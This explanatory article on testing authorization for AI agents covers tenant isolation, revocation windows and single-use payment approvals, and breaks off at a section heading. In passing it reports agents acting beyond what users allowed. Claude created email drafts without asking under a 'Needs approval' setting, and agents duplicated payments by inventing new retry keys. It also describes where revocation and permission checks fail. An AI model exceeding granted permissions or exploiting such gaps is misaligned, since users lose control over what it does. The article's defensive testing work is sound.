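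Suppose the accounts-payable agent has 12 tools and acts under three identities: a clerk, a manager who approves payments, and a scheduled process with nobody signed in. Testing every tool under every identity, with each firm trying to reach the other's records, takes 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 forbidden requests. Each identity at each firm also has to use each tool successfully on its own firm's records, which adds 72 controls and makes 144 requests in all. If Firm A's clerk can read record A-1041, the clerk's token works and the record exists, so a refusal to Firm B's clerk can't be due to a missing record.

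Many of the 72 forbidden requests run the same code. To find out which ones, the tester reads the source or traces a request through the system, then groups the tools by the code that decides access.

| Code that decides access | Tools |
|---|---|
| Shared record lookup | Read an invoice, read a purchase order, read a supplier's details, add a comment |
| Database list query | List invoices, show monthly totals |
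| Search index | Search invoices |
| Background worker | Export invoices, set a payment alert |
| File store | Download a scan |
| Payment service | Prepare a payment |
| Memory store | Recall a saved note |

Testing one tool from each of the seven groups reduces the number to 7 × 3 × 2 = 42. If the service uses the same code to read the firm from a clerk's token and a manager's token, the tests can use the clerk's token alone, which leaves 7 × 2 × 2 = 28.

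That grouping could be wrong, or become wrong when someone rewrites a tool, so the tester adds one forbidden request for each of the five tools left out and one by the manager for each of the seven groups. This brings the total to 40. Cached answers need a few more tests, because a cache can sit in front of several of these tools and the tests must run in a particular order.

Testing only one of the two directions can miss a leak. Suppose Firm A was the provider's first customer, and some old code defaults to Firm A whenever a request doesn't specify a firm. Firm B's clerk could then see Firm A's invoices, even though every attempt by Firm A to read Firm B's would correctly fail.

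The number of customers matters less. A provider with 1,000 customers has 999,000 ordered pairs, but testing one pair is enough if the same code and configuration serve every customer. A customer with a separate database or an older version needs its own pair.

Running only 40 cases saves time mostly on exports and alerts, where the tester has to wait for a job to finish, because a machine can send 144 simple requests quickly. It is reasonable to run the 40 cases after every change and all 72 overnight, with their controls both times.

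Testers also have to update the matrix as the tools change. In the documentation for its current MCP server, Asana tells users to request the live list of tools with a standard command. A test suite can send the same command at the start of each run and fail if it finds a tool that isn't in the matrix. Similarly, if a client can't supply an account for some role, AppSec Labs reports that part of the matrix as untested rather than assuming it is sound.

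### "Not found" or "forbidden"

OWASP's matrix has a field for the response code each service should return when it refuses access. The sample uses 403, the HTTP code for "forbidden", and reports an error if a service returns anything other than the expected code for success or refusal, so a crash doesn't count as a refusal.

Between firms, "not found" (code 404) is usually better, because Firm A doesn't need to know that B-2207 exists. In tests of a system called Nexus, a request from the wrong tenant received that reply and no data. Within a firm, "forbidden" is often more useful. If a clerk at Firm A gets that reply for an invoice that only managers may read, the clerk knows to ask a manager. An agent that received "not found" might instead conclude that the invoice was lost and ask the supplier to resend it.

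A "not found" reply is harder to test, however. If the query filters by owner, the database returns nothing for B-2207, just as it would if the invoice had never existed, and the log may contain only "no matching record". So a tester can't tell from the reply or the logged reason whether the tenant rule blocked the request.

The evidence has to come from the two positive controls, in which Firm B's clerk reads B-2207 and Firm A's clerk reads A-1041.

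A "Forbidden" response also needs a control, because the clerk may lack permission for the whole tool. But if the service returns "Forbidden" only after finding the record, the response at least shows that the record existed.

### Records that two firms share

Firm B may deliberately share a record with Firm A, so a rule that Firm A must never receive Firm B's records is simple to test but sometimes wrong. Suppose the two firms rent a warehouse together and the landlord bills Firm B, which shares invoice B-2310 with Firm A's clerk so that Firm A can check its half. A test that enforces the rule will fail even though the system is working properly, and an engineer who changes the system to pass the test will break the sharing.

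The rule therefore needs an exception. Someone at Firm A may read a Firm B record if Firm B has shared it with them for that purpose. Invoice B-2310 then becomes the positive control, and the tests check how far the share extends.

| Request by Firm A's clerk | Required result |
|---|---|
| Read B-2310 | The invoice reaches the agent |
| Read B-2207, which Firm B hasn't shared | "Not found" |
| Change or pay B-2310 | "Forbidden", since the clerk already knows that it exists |
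| List the landlord's other invoices to Firm B | No Firm B invoice except B-2310 |
| Share B-2310 with someone else at Firm A | "Forbidden" |

The provider still has to decide whether sharing an invoice also shares its scan and the comments Firm B's staff made about it. It also has to decide where the invoice appears. B-2310 might appear in Firm A's search results but not in its monthly totals, since Firm A doesn't owe the whole amount. The tester can't write the expected results until the provider has made these decisions. The tester should also give B-2310 its own marker so that an automatic check can tell a permitted appearance from a leak.

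Other records are open to everyone. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* points out that even a user who hasn't signed in may be allowed to access some resources, such as a login page. In the accounts-payable service, a list of tax codes might be the same for all customers, so the tester shouldn't plant a marker there.

A bookkeeper who works for both firms is a harder case, because a check of the bookkeeper's own rights will allow both A-1041 and B-2207. But if the bookkeeper asks the agent for Firm A's monthly report and the agent includes Quillmoor's invoice, Firm B's data reaches everyone at Firm A who reads the report. The provider can prevent this by issuing a token for one firm at a time. The test then signs in as the bookkeeper, selects Firm A and requests B-2207, which the service should refuse. After the bookkeeper switches to Firm B, the same request should succeed.

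## Access withdrawn while an agent is working

A user's rights can also change during a task. Suppose Firm A's clerk leaves the firm at noon, when the agent is halfway through the week's invoices. The agent still holds a token it received a few minutes earlier, and several of its requests are queued. A revocation test checks what the agent can still do after noon.

### Removing access before and during a task

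Nexus is a platform that lets an agent running in one place act on computers and phones elsewhere. The caller chooses the devices and grants specific operations, such as reading files in a certain folder, for one run of the agent. The agent sends each command to Nexus's cloud service, which checks the caller's permissions and passes the command to the device. *Nexus* (Nexilume Research, 2026) tested these checks with a task in which an agent reads a file on the caller's computer and writes a new one.

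The researchers ran ten scenarios three times each. Four vary the caller's permissions, and the other six concern the web page that shows a run's progress and results. To open that page, a viewer must sign in as the right user in the right tenant and present a proof, a signed credential for that run.

| Scenario | Result in all three repetitions |
|---|---|
| Caller grants reading and writing | The new file is correct |
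| Caller restores access after removing it | The new file is correct |
| Caller grants reading only | The agent reads the file but can't write one, and the run fails |
| Caller removes access before submitting the task | The run fails without any command to the computer |
| Valid proof | The page opens |
| No proof, a proof for another run, or an altered proof (three scenarios) | "Not found" |
| Valid proof, wrong tenant | "Not found" |
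| Valid proof, viewer not signed in | Refused with code 401, which asks the viewer to sign in |

The scenarios with missing or removed permissions are weaker evidence than they look because, according to the paper, the checks rely partly on a code library that runs inside the agent's process. An agent that bypassed the library might get further, so a tester should also send the forbidden command directly to the cloud service.

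A separate test covered expiry. A proof opened the page at first but failed 3,605.6 seconds later, just over an hour, and a new proof then worked. The researchers renewed the viewer's login before the second attempt so that an expired login couldn't cause the refusal. The test doesn't establish that the proof lasted an hour, because a proof that expired after five minutes would have given the same results. Another request at minute 59 would have shown whether the proof still worked then.

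The hardest case to set up is withdrawing access between two steps of a running task, since a read may take only a fraction of a second. The researchers stopped the program that carries out commands on the caller's computer, which left the agent's first read waiting in a queue. In six runs they then removed the caller's permissions before restarting the program, and in six matching runs they confirmed the permissions instead.

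All six runs with confirmed permissions finished. In the other six, the queued read went through, but the service never created a command for the write and no new file appeared. The interruption didn't cause the difference, because it happened in every run. The agent's own code didn't cause the refusal either, because it still held a copy of the original permissions. The refusal therefore came from a check of the caller's current permissions. Six pairs are enough to establish that this check exists, but they could easily miss a rare timing error.

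### Whether the queued read is a pass

The researchers treat the read as work the caller had already authorized, and by that standard Nexus passed all six times. But the agent received the contents of a file after the caller had withdrawn access to it, and many customers would call that a failure. A tester can't decide between these views from the results alone, so the policy needs to specify when the service checks access.

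| Sentence in the policy | Queued read | Later write |
|---|---|---|
| "The service checks access when it accepts a request." | May finish | Must fail |
| "The service checks access again just before it carries out a request." | Must fail | Must fail |
| "No data reaches the agent after access ends." | Must fail, even if the read has already begun | Must fail |

Checking access only when a request is accepted is the simplest rule to build, and it avoids leaving work half done. But the request may then wait for an unpredictable time. In Nexus, the read waited as long as the researchers kept the program stopped, and a laptop closed on Friday could hold a request until Monday. The strictest rule is hard to meet because a reply may already be crossing the network when access ends.

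For the accounts-payable agent, a second check just before each operation is probably the best choice. A late read is hard to put right because, as the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes, revocation can't recall information that somebody has already received. The provider might write: "After a clerk's access ends, the service starts no more operations for that clerk, including any already queued. A database query that has already started may finish, and a payment that the bank has already accepted stands." Under that policy, the six queued reads in Nexus would be failures, but the query already running at minute 45 in the review's workflow on withdrawn access would be allowed to finish.

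The policy should also cover what happens to queued work when access returns. In another *Nexus* experiment, the researchers replaced an Android phone's credential on the server while the phone still held the old one. The phone couldn't collect a waiting command in any of six runs. In six other runs, where its credential stayed valid, it completed the command every time. When the researchers paired the locked-out phone again, all six waiting commands ran. That was convenient in the experiment, where the command only opened the phone's settings and expired after two minutes. But if the provider mistakenly locked a clerk out on Friday and restored the account on Monday, Firm A might not want Friday's payments to go out without a new instruction.

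### What exactly somebody has revoked

"We revoked the agent's access" can refer to at least six different events. Many services use OAuth, a standard for giving an application limited access to a user's account. The application gets an access token from an authorization server and sends it with each request. It often also gets a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires.

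| What the provider withdraws | What should stop | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Requests with that token | The refresh token, which gets the agent a new access token |
| Refresh token | New access tokens | The current access token, until it expires |
| Session | The clerk's current login | Tokens the agent already holds |
| Stored approval, such as "always allow" | Later actions without a new approval | Actions already in a queue |
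| Child credential, which the agent gave to a helper | The helper's requests | The agent's own requests, and any credential the helper passed on |
| The clerk's account | New logins | Sessions and tokens from before, unless the provider ends those too |

The OAuth standard for revocation, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If a server doesn't support revoking access tokens, an agent can keep using its current one after the provider revokes its refresh token. When a server that supports both revokes a refresh token, it should also revoke the access tokens that came from it.

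Closing a user's account may not end all access, because administrators can lock the password and leave the user's other ways of logging in untouched. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, proposes a single request that tells an authorization server to revoke all of a user's existing tokens and require a new login. This would suit the clerk who leaves at noon, but it would be excessive if the clerk only wanted to disconnect the agent, because it would also log the clerk out of everything else that relies on that server.

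A tester should specify, in the test's starting state, exactly what was revoked. "The clerk's access is revoked" is too vague, because a request that must fail after the provider closes the account may be legitimate after the clerk merely signs out.

### How long a revoked token may keep working

Even after the provider revokes the right token, the invoice service may keep accepting it. An access token can be self-contained, meaning it includes the permissions and the expiry time. The service can then check the token without contacting the authorization server, which makes the check fast. But revoking the token doesn't change its contents, so the service accepts it until it expires.

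Alternatively, the service can ask the authorization server about each token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard request for this, and the server replies that the token is or isn't active. The service may cache the reply to save time, though Richer warns that its information is then less current. Revocations can also take time to propagate, and Lodderstedt and colleagues note that some servers may learn of one later than others.

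The provider can calculate the longest permitted delay, or revocation window, from three numbers. In this example, access tokens last 15 minutes, the service caches the result of a token check for 60 seconds, and a revocation takes up to 20 seconds to reach every authorization server.

With self-contained tokens, the worst case is the sum of all three delays. The clerk leaves at 12:00:00. At 12:00:20 the agent refreshes its token at the last server that hasn't yet received the change, and gets a new token valid until 12:15:20. Just before that token expires, the service accepts it and caches the decision for another 60 seconds. The agent can therefore read invoices until 12:16:20. If the service checks the expiry time on every request, access ends at 12:15:20 instead.

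If the service checks each token's status with a server, the token's lifetime hardly matters. But a server that hasn't been notified of the withdrawal could still reply "active" at 12:00:20, and the service could rely on that reply until 12:01:20.

| Design | Window in seconds | Access must end by | Invoices read at two per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained tokens that last 15 minutes | 20 + 900 + 60 = 980 | 12:16:20 | 1,960 |
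| Self-contained tokens that last 5 minutes | 20 + 300 + 60 = 380 | 12:06:20 | 760 |
| Service asks and keeps the answer | 20 + 60 = 80 | 12:01:20 | 160 |
| Service asks every time | 20 | 12:00:20 | 40 |

The last column matters more for an agent than for a person, because in 16 minutes a clerk clicking through a website might open a dozen invoices, while an agent could copy most of the archive.

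Shortening the window in which a revoked agent can still act adds delay. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), a design proposal, suggests tokens that last about five minutes as one option, so that a revoked agent fails at its next refresh. It also describes a service that checks each token online, with extra delay that it calls acceptable in most cases. For reading invoices, an 80-second window may be fine. The provider could still have the service check the token online before every payment, since payments are much rarer.

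The policy should state the window the provider has chosen, so the tester knows which results to count. With a window of 80 seconds, a read at 12:00:30 may succeed or fail, and the tester records the result without scoring it as a pass or a failure. A read at 12:05 must fail, even though the token hasn't expired.

### When the notice doesn't arrive

The calculation assumes that notice of the revocation reaches every enforcement point. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They placed eight gateways, each with its own record of who had access, in front of a file store and a database. Two receivers took in revocation notices, and each passed them on to four gateways.

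When everything worked, the gateways refused every call after a revocation. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its four gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation notice, so the revocation appeared complete to the sender. Of the 225 calls in total, 112 went to those four gateways, which accepted all of them. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in another 30 on a second set of machines. The researchers had fixed each gateway's share of calls in advance, so the proportion accepted, roughly half, does not indicate how often revocation fails in practice.

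They repeated the experiment with a working agent, using ten tasks and revoking access just after its first tool call. When the notice arrived, the gateways refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When it didn't, they accepted 344 calls, of which 145 changed a file or the database.

Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages, from when the issuer records it to when there is no further effect. They argue that evidence from the first four stages, which end when a receiver has stored the notice, cannot show that the revocation worked. The sender would see the same messages whether or not the last connection was broken. A tester therefore has to send the forbidden request through each gateway separately and then check the file store and the database. A test that sent only one request could pass by using a healthy gateway, even if another gateway was faulty.

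Queued work can also run after access is withdrawn, because the component that carries it out may never check the token. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a controller that cancels a task, revokes its token and detects that the agent's process has exited. But a message the agent sent earlier is still in another system's queue, and a worker there acts on it. In their tests, neither cancelling the task nor withdrawing the authority at its source stopped an action that was already scheduled. The action failed only when they added a check at the point where it would take effect.

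In the accounts-payable service, that point is the worker that sends payments to the bank. If the worker doesn't check the clerk's access again, none of the windows above apply to payments, and the limit is how long a payment waits in the queue.

### A test in five steps

The following sequence tests the 80-second window. The provider revokes the clerk's grant, the permission that lets the agent act for the clerk and the source of both the agent's tokens.

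| Time | Step | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| 11:59:50 | Refresh the agent's token, then read A-1041 | Both succeed |
| 12:00:00 | Revoke the grant | The server confirms |
| 12:01:30 | Read A-1041 again with the same access token | The service refuses, and nothing from A-1041 reaches the agent |
| 12:01:35 | Try the refresh token | The server issues no access token |
| 12:01:40 | Read A-1041 for a second clerk at Firm A, through the same agent | The full invoice arrives |

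The first read comes shortly before the revocation so that the service has a recent answer saved, which is the situation most likely to go wrong. The access token is valid until 12:14:50, so expiry can't be the reason for the refusal at 12:01:30. With self-contained tokens, the test couldn't require a refusal until 12:16:20. The token would have expired by then, so only the refresh step would test the revocation.

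The refresh at 11:59:50 shows that the refresh token worked. Some servers issue a new refresh token at each refresh, and a tester who kept using the old one would get a refusal unrelated to the revocation.

The server's confirmation doesn't by itself show that the agent's token was revoked. Under the standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, a server also reports success when the token in the request is invalid, because an invalid token needs no revoking. If the tester mistypes the token, the server will confirm the request, the agent will keep its access, and the invoice service will appear to be at fault. Checking whether the token is active doesn't help much with the diagnosis either. Under Richer's standard, the server answers "not active" both when the token doesn't exist and when the service asking has no right to ask, and the standard recommends giving no reason. The tester has to look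 for the reason in the authorization server's log.

The last step comes from *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026), which measured what coding agents have the power to do. It lists 599 outcomes, each with conditions that decide whether it has happened. One outcome, the revocation of a refresh token, counts only if a new attempt to use the token produces no access token and a separate control grant remains valid. Without the check on the control grant, a server that had crashed or revoked everyone's access would pass.

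The second clerk's request differs from the forbidden one only in whose grant it relies on. The provider might add a control from Firm B, since Zhu and Wang warn that shutting down a shared worker can also stop work another customer authorized.

Other entries on the list in *AuthorityLens* suggest further tests. In one, an agent revoking an SSH key, which lets its holder log in to a server, must also end the session already opened with that key, while a second key continues to work. Another entry removes a user's only permission to read a code repository. A test should expect a refusal only if the user has no other source of access. If Firm A's clerk can read A-1041 both personally and as a member of the finance team, the clerk should still be able to read it after the personal permission is removed. The tester should start with a clerk who has one source of access, then add a case with two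 sources and remove both.

### Revocation in commercial agents

Users of commercial products often can't run such a sequence, because they see only menus and replies. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five products in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. They used new accounts in clean environments. Where a product allowed it, they granted access to a Gmail account or a folder, gave the agent a task that needed it, and tried each available setting in a new session. They then withdrew the access, requested the same task again to see whether the agent failed, and checked whether the menus showed the change.

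The most serious finding on revocation concerned Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that works with the user's files. The researchers found no way within the app to withdraw permission to read or delete files in a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and still had it when the user reopened them. This contradicted the app's message that the permission would end with a new task. As far as the researchers could tell, the only permanent remedies were the operating system's controls, if there were any, or removing the app.

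A test that opened a new session after the revocation would have passed. If a product keeps old sessions, the tester has to return to the session where the user gave permission and repeat the request there.

A user can also withdraw part of a permission, for example by changing a setting from "Always allow" to "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner found that Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking even when the setting was "Needs approval". In the browser's log, the outgoing request was marked as needing no approval. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.

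That log was valuable because, in the rest of the method, a refusal could have come from the model alone. The products change quickly, so these results describe the versions from early summer 2026. Research prototypes were no better at letting users withdraw access. Of the 21 proposed permission systems the two researchers reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those only between sessions.

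Withdrawing one means of access may also leave another open. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval, but its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in the coding agent OpenCode. Its planning mode removes the main agent's ordinary file editor but not the command line, and the agent could still produce the same 537 outcomes as in normal mode. In Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, the planning mode also removes the command line, and the number of possible outcomes fell from 552 to 76. After a revocation, the tester should therefore repeat the original request and also try to get the same result by other means.

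### The number of systems to reach

The accounts-payable agent may hold one token for the invoice service, another for Firm A's email and a third for its bank, each from a different issuer. Revoking one does not revoke the others.

An incident in August 2025 showed how large this problem can become. Hundreds of businesses had given Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for assessing sales leads, tokens for their Salesforce accounts. Attackers stole these tokens and used them to copy customer data. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, counts more than 700 affected organizations and dates the copying to August 8–17. Each organization's systems checked the tokens separately and found them valid. Drift's credentials were revoked on August 20, but Cloudflare, one of the victims, didn't hear of the theft until August 23.

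Kolhe argues that the main gap is the lack of a shared way to communicate revocations. Kolhe works on agent security for Okta, which sells products for this purpose, but the dates support the argument. For the accounts-payable agent, the provider needs a list of every issuer that has given the agent a token, and the five-step test has to run against each one.

Even a complete list of the agent's own tokens would have missed the 104 Cloudflare API tokens in the data exposed at Cloudflare, and revoking Drift's access did not disable them. If a comment on invoice A-1041 contains the password to a supplier's website, the password will still work after the agent loses its access, and Firm A has to change it separately.

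## One approval used twice

Some permissions should stop working once they have been used. Suppose a manager at Firm A approves a payment of €500 to a supplier for invoice A-1072, and the agent makes the payment. If the agent then tries to pay the same invoice again, the approval is still genuine, the token is current and the invoice belongs to Firm A, so checks on identity, tenant and revocation would all allow the second payment.

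The tester counts transfers and treats the wording of the reply as secondary, because the forbidden effect is a second transfer of €500. If the agent repeats a request because it never received a reply, the service can reasonably return the receipt for the first payment. If the provider writes the rule as "the service must reject a repeated payment request", the tester would check for an error message and fail some systems that work properly.

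### Why the same request arrives twice

| What happened | What the payment service receives | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Replay: somebody presents the used approval again to get another payment | A copy of the first request, or a new request with the old approval | No second transfer |
| Retry: the agent got no reply and doesn't know whether the payment went through | A copy of the first request | One transfer in total, and the original receipt if there is one |
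| Duplicate delivery: the agent sent one request, but a queue or network delivered it twice | Two copies of one request | One transfer |
| Second action: the manager also approves A-1073, another €500 invoice from the same supplier | A new request that looks much like the first | A second transfer |

A thief's replay can be byte-for-byte identical to a retry from an agent with a bad connection, so the service can't always tell them apart. That matters little if neither can cause a second transfer. But the service does have to distinguish a retry from the second invoice, and it can't use the supplier or amount to do so because they are the same in both.

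In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala gives a simple version of the retry test for an agent that requests access to a dashboard. The tester simulates a timeout after the system has saved the request but before the agent receives the tracking number, then sends the same request again. Exactly one request should exist, and the agent should receive the original tracking number. A request for a different dashboard would need a new confirmation from the user.

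### How KedgeFlow limits an approval to one use

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a control system for agents that change a company's computer infrastructure. It starts from three ways to misuse a valid approval. An agent with approval to take a test machine out of service might name a production database instead. Two tasks might present the same approval at once, and both might succeed if the gateways that check it don't share a record of its use. If the reply to a request gets lost, the agent might repeat an operation that had already worked.

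KedgeFlow deals with all three in one sequence. For the €500 payment it would run like this:

1. The agent proposes the payment, and the system freezes the proposal. Nobody can now change the bank account, the amount or the invoice number.
2. A controller that the agent can't influence checks the proposal against the policy and signs a grant for exactly this payment. The grant points to an allowance, which permits one use. If the controller replaces an unused grant, the new one points to the same allowance.
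3. The agent presents the grant to a gateway. The gateway compares the request with the grant, then claims the allowance in a database that all gateways share. The claim is atomic, meaning that the database checks that the allowance is unused and marks it as used in a single step that no other request can interrupt.
4. The gateway obtains a credential for the bank, which the agent never holds, and checks again that the current policy permits the payment.
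5. The gateway sends the payment.
6. The gateway records the outcome. If no reply arrives, it tries to record "unknown", and the allowance stays used.

The gateway has to claim the allowance before it sends the payment, because otherwise a second request could arrive after the payment but before the gateway records it. A failure after the claim therefore uses up the approval even though the supplier has received nothing. For instance, KedgeFlow doesn't give the allowance back if the gateway can't obtain the bank credential.

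### The tests and their limits

He and Yu first tested the claim step on its own. Groups of 32 or 128 callers competed for each of 82 allowances, for a total of 6,560 attempts. Exactly one caller succeeded for each allowance, and the database refused the other 6,478 attempts.

These results alone couldn't rule out a rare timing fault. If a system let two callers through in 3% of races, 82 races would still show no failures about one time in twelve. The design is a better reason for confidence, because etcd, the database many companies use to coordinate servers, carries out each claim as one transaction.

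This first test sent nothing to any target, so a successful claim in it did not produce an effect. In another test, 32 simultaneous calls reached the gateway with one grant. The gateway sent one request, the target made one change, and the other 31 calls failed because the allowance was used up. To test a lost response, He and Yu had the target make the change and then return an error. The gateway recorded the outcome as unknown. When the agent called again under a new request number, the gateway refused the call and sent nothing to the target.

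The gateway also refused requests whose resource or parameters differed from the approved ones, and it did so before claiming the allowance. This order prevents a faulty or hostile request from using up a legitimate approval.

In one test, He and Yu used a deliberately permissive policy that allowed an undesirable shutdown of a machine. KedgeFlow issued a valid grant for the shutdown, claimed the allowance once and carried it out. Likewise, if Firm A's manager approves a fraudulent invoice, a single-use approval only prevents Firm A from paying it twice.

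The evidence also comes from a small setup. All three copies of the database ran on one workstation, the target was a stand-in built to reject outdated requests, and the tests didn't include a database server crash. He and Yu don't claim that a real service would carry out each action exactly once. A bank, for example, could receive one request from the gateway and still process it twice.

In the lost-response test, the refusal protects the target but doesn't tell the agent whether the first attempt worked. If the invoice still looks unpaid, the agent may ask the manager to approve it again, and the new approval comes with a new allowance. KedgeFlow doesn't detect that the two allowances are for the same payment. He and Yu leave it to the controller to avoid issuing both.

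### Idempotency keys and nonces

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, but sending €500 isn't. An idempotency key lets a caller repeat a payment request without paying twice. The caller attaches the key, a unique label, to the request, and the service stores it with the result. At the payment company Stripe, a second request with the same key and details returns the original charge, while one with the same key but different details produces an error.

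A nonce is a value that a service accepts only once, usually tied to one message or one permission. The service blocks replays by rejecting a nonce it has already accepted. Idempotency keys are better suited to retries, because the service responds to a repeated key with the earlier result. A service may need to record used permissions separately from received requests, since a new request can carry a permission that has already been used.

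Neither helps if the agent makes up a new value for the same invoice. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how often this happens using LIMBO, a benchmark in which nine models worked with six simulated services that sometimes failed. When every service accepted keys, agents attached them in 98% of runs without further help, and the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents sometimes repeated a request while the original was still on its way. None of the 432 repeats with the original key caused a duplicate, but 68% of the 56 repeats whose first attempt had no key did. In two cases the agent created a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries duplicated the action.

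Whether a model reuses a key can depend on incidental wording. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an extra one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two other versions of GPT-5.6 made the right choice every time.

The program around the model should therefore create the key, and the choice of inputs matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a key computed from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a block of time. With five-minute blocks, a payment at 12:04:50 and its retry at 12:05:10 would get different keys. Two agents working on the same invoice would also get different keys. If the content included only the supplier and the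 amount, invoices A-1072 and A-1073 could get the same key, and the second would go unpaid.

For the accounts-payable agent, a better key combines the firm, the invoice number and the instalment number, such as "Firm A, A-1072, payment 1". A new approval for the same payment then produces the same key. The key includes the instalment number because Firm A may legitimately pay a large invoice in two halves. This key won't prevent a double payment if the supplier sends the same bill under two invoice numbers. Whoever checks the invoices is responsible for catching that.

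### Separate records and restarts

A key or nonce works only as long as the service keeps a record of it. Suppose the provider runs two payment servers, each with its own list of used keys. If the first request goes to one server and the retry to the other, both will treat the key as unused and pay.

A similar problem occurs in x402, a protocol that lets an agent pay for a single web request, often about a cent. The agent signs a payment and attaches it to the request. The payment then settles on a blockchain, where a nonce ensures that it settles only once. But the web server that sells the data is a separate system, and the nonce doesn't record whether the server has already delivered data for that payment.

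Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, sent the same payment repeatedly. A server that kept no record of its own delivered the data once for every copy, and on a live endpoint one payment produced 248 deliveries. The seller bears the loss here, whereas Firm A would bear it if A-1072 were paid twice. Both failures occur because the system that delivers the data or makes the payment has no record that it has already done so.

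Li and colleagues recommend that the server atomically claim the combination of payment and resource before it delivers anything. It has to keep a record of the claim for longer than the payment remains valid, or somebody could reuse the payment after the record is deleted. The server should also identify a payment by its meaning, because if it compares only the raw text, a caller can reorder the fields and the same payment will look new.

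A payment also has to name the resource it pays for. Otherwise, a system that checks for reuse by recording pairs of payments and resources would accept the same payment for a different resource, because that pair would be new. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of reuse in AP2, a protocol in which a user signs a mandate for an agent's purchase. An agent might present a mandate twice for the same purchase, often because of an aggressive retry loop, or somebody might redirect the mandate to another merchant while its signature remains valid. Security research on agent payment protocols has concentrated on x402 and AP2, according to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), so there is less evidence about the others.

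A restart can also erase the record of used keys if the payment server keeps it only in memory. A record in a database survives a restart, but if an administrator restores last night's backup, approvals used this morning will show as unused. He and Yu warn against restoring an old copy of the allowances.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes replay tests that include restarts. The system it tests controls what an agent may do with things it has acquired, such as a cloud machine or a credential. Each protected action needs a single-use permit, and carrying out the action fills a slot that can't be filled again. The researchers tried to reuse a filled slot once for each of five kinds of resource, and every attempt failed. They also stopped the system at 20 different points and rebuilt it from its saved files. No action took effect twice,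 and all 32 further attempts to replay a permit failed. If the system stops after carrying out an action but before replying, it returns the original receipt after restarting.

Zhu and Wang also gave the agent a new grant for the same action, and the grant led to the same slot. This covers the case that KedgeFlow leaves to its controller, as long as the action keeps its original key. But the slot's identity includes the policy version, so a tester should also repeat an old request after a policy update.

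Most of these actions only wrote a local receipt. In two tests with real software containers, the first start went ahead and the replay didn't trigger a second start request. The restarts covered only the controlling program, so they provide little evidence about a failed disk.

### Tests for one €500 payment

The tester connects the payment service to a test bank that records every transfer, and uses a new invoice for each test so that one result can't affect the next. Each of these invoices appears in the table as A-1072.

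| Test | What the tester does | Required result at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence | Pay A-1072, wait for the receipt, then send the identical request again | One transfer |
| In parallel | Send 32 identical requests at once, divided between both payment servers | One transfer |
| After a timeout | Block the reply once the bank has paid, then send the request again | One transfer |
| After a restart | Pay, stop and restart both payment servers, then send the request again | One transfer |
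| One field changed | Present the unused approval with a different bank account, then with €600, then with the original details | One transfer, with the original details |
| New approval | Pay, then have the manager approve A-1072 again and send it with a new request number | One transfer |
| Positive control | Pay A-1072, then pay A-1073, which has its own approval and the same supplier and amount | Two transfers |

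Without the positive control, a service that identifies payments by supplier and amount would pass every test.

The parallel test can pass without testing overlapping requests. If the requests arrive a few milliseconds apart, the first may finish before the second begins, as in the sequence test. To make them overlap, the tester can add a short pause to the test copy between looking up the key and recording it. The tester should first confirm that the test fails on a version without the shared record, producing two transfers.

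A timeout can mean that the request never reached the bank, that the bank paid but the reply got lost, or that the request is still on its way. The table covers the lost reply. If the request never arrived, a retry should normally make the first transfer, although a system like KedgeFlow would refuse the retry and wait for a new approval. The provider has to decide which behavior it wants.

A delayed request is the hardest to handle. Suppose the agent sends the payment at 12:00:00 and gets a timeout. At 12:00:20 it checks the bank's list of transfers, finds nothing, and pays again. At 12:01:30 the original request reaches the bank. When the agent checked the list, it couldn't tell whether that request was delayed or lost.

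The six strongest models in LIMBO had instructions to perform every action exactly once. When the reply got lost, they produced a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before trying again. The duplicate rate was 56% when the original request was delayed rather than lost, and 74% when the network delivered one request twice, since the agent then sees no error and has no reason to check.

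Waiting longer helps only if the delay has a known limit. In a smaller experiment with four models, Li delayed requests by 90 seconds, and a rule to wait two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged up to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84%. The tester should therefore include a request in the suite that arrives after the agent has stopped waiting.

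The restart test also has several versions, because a server might stop after it records the key but before it contacts the bank, or after the bank pays but before the server saves the receipt. He and Yu list five such moments in KedgeFlow but didn't run crash tests at any of them. The provider should also restore an old backup in the test environment and resend a payment that the service made after the backup.

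### Showing that no second payment happened

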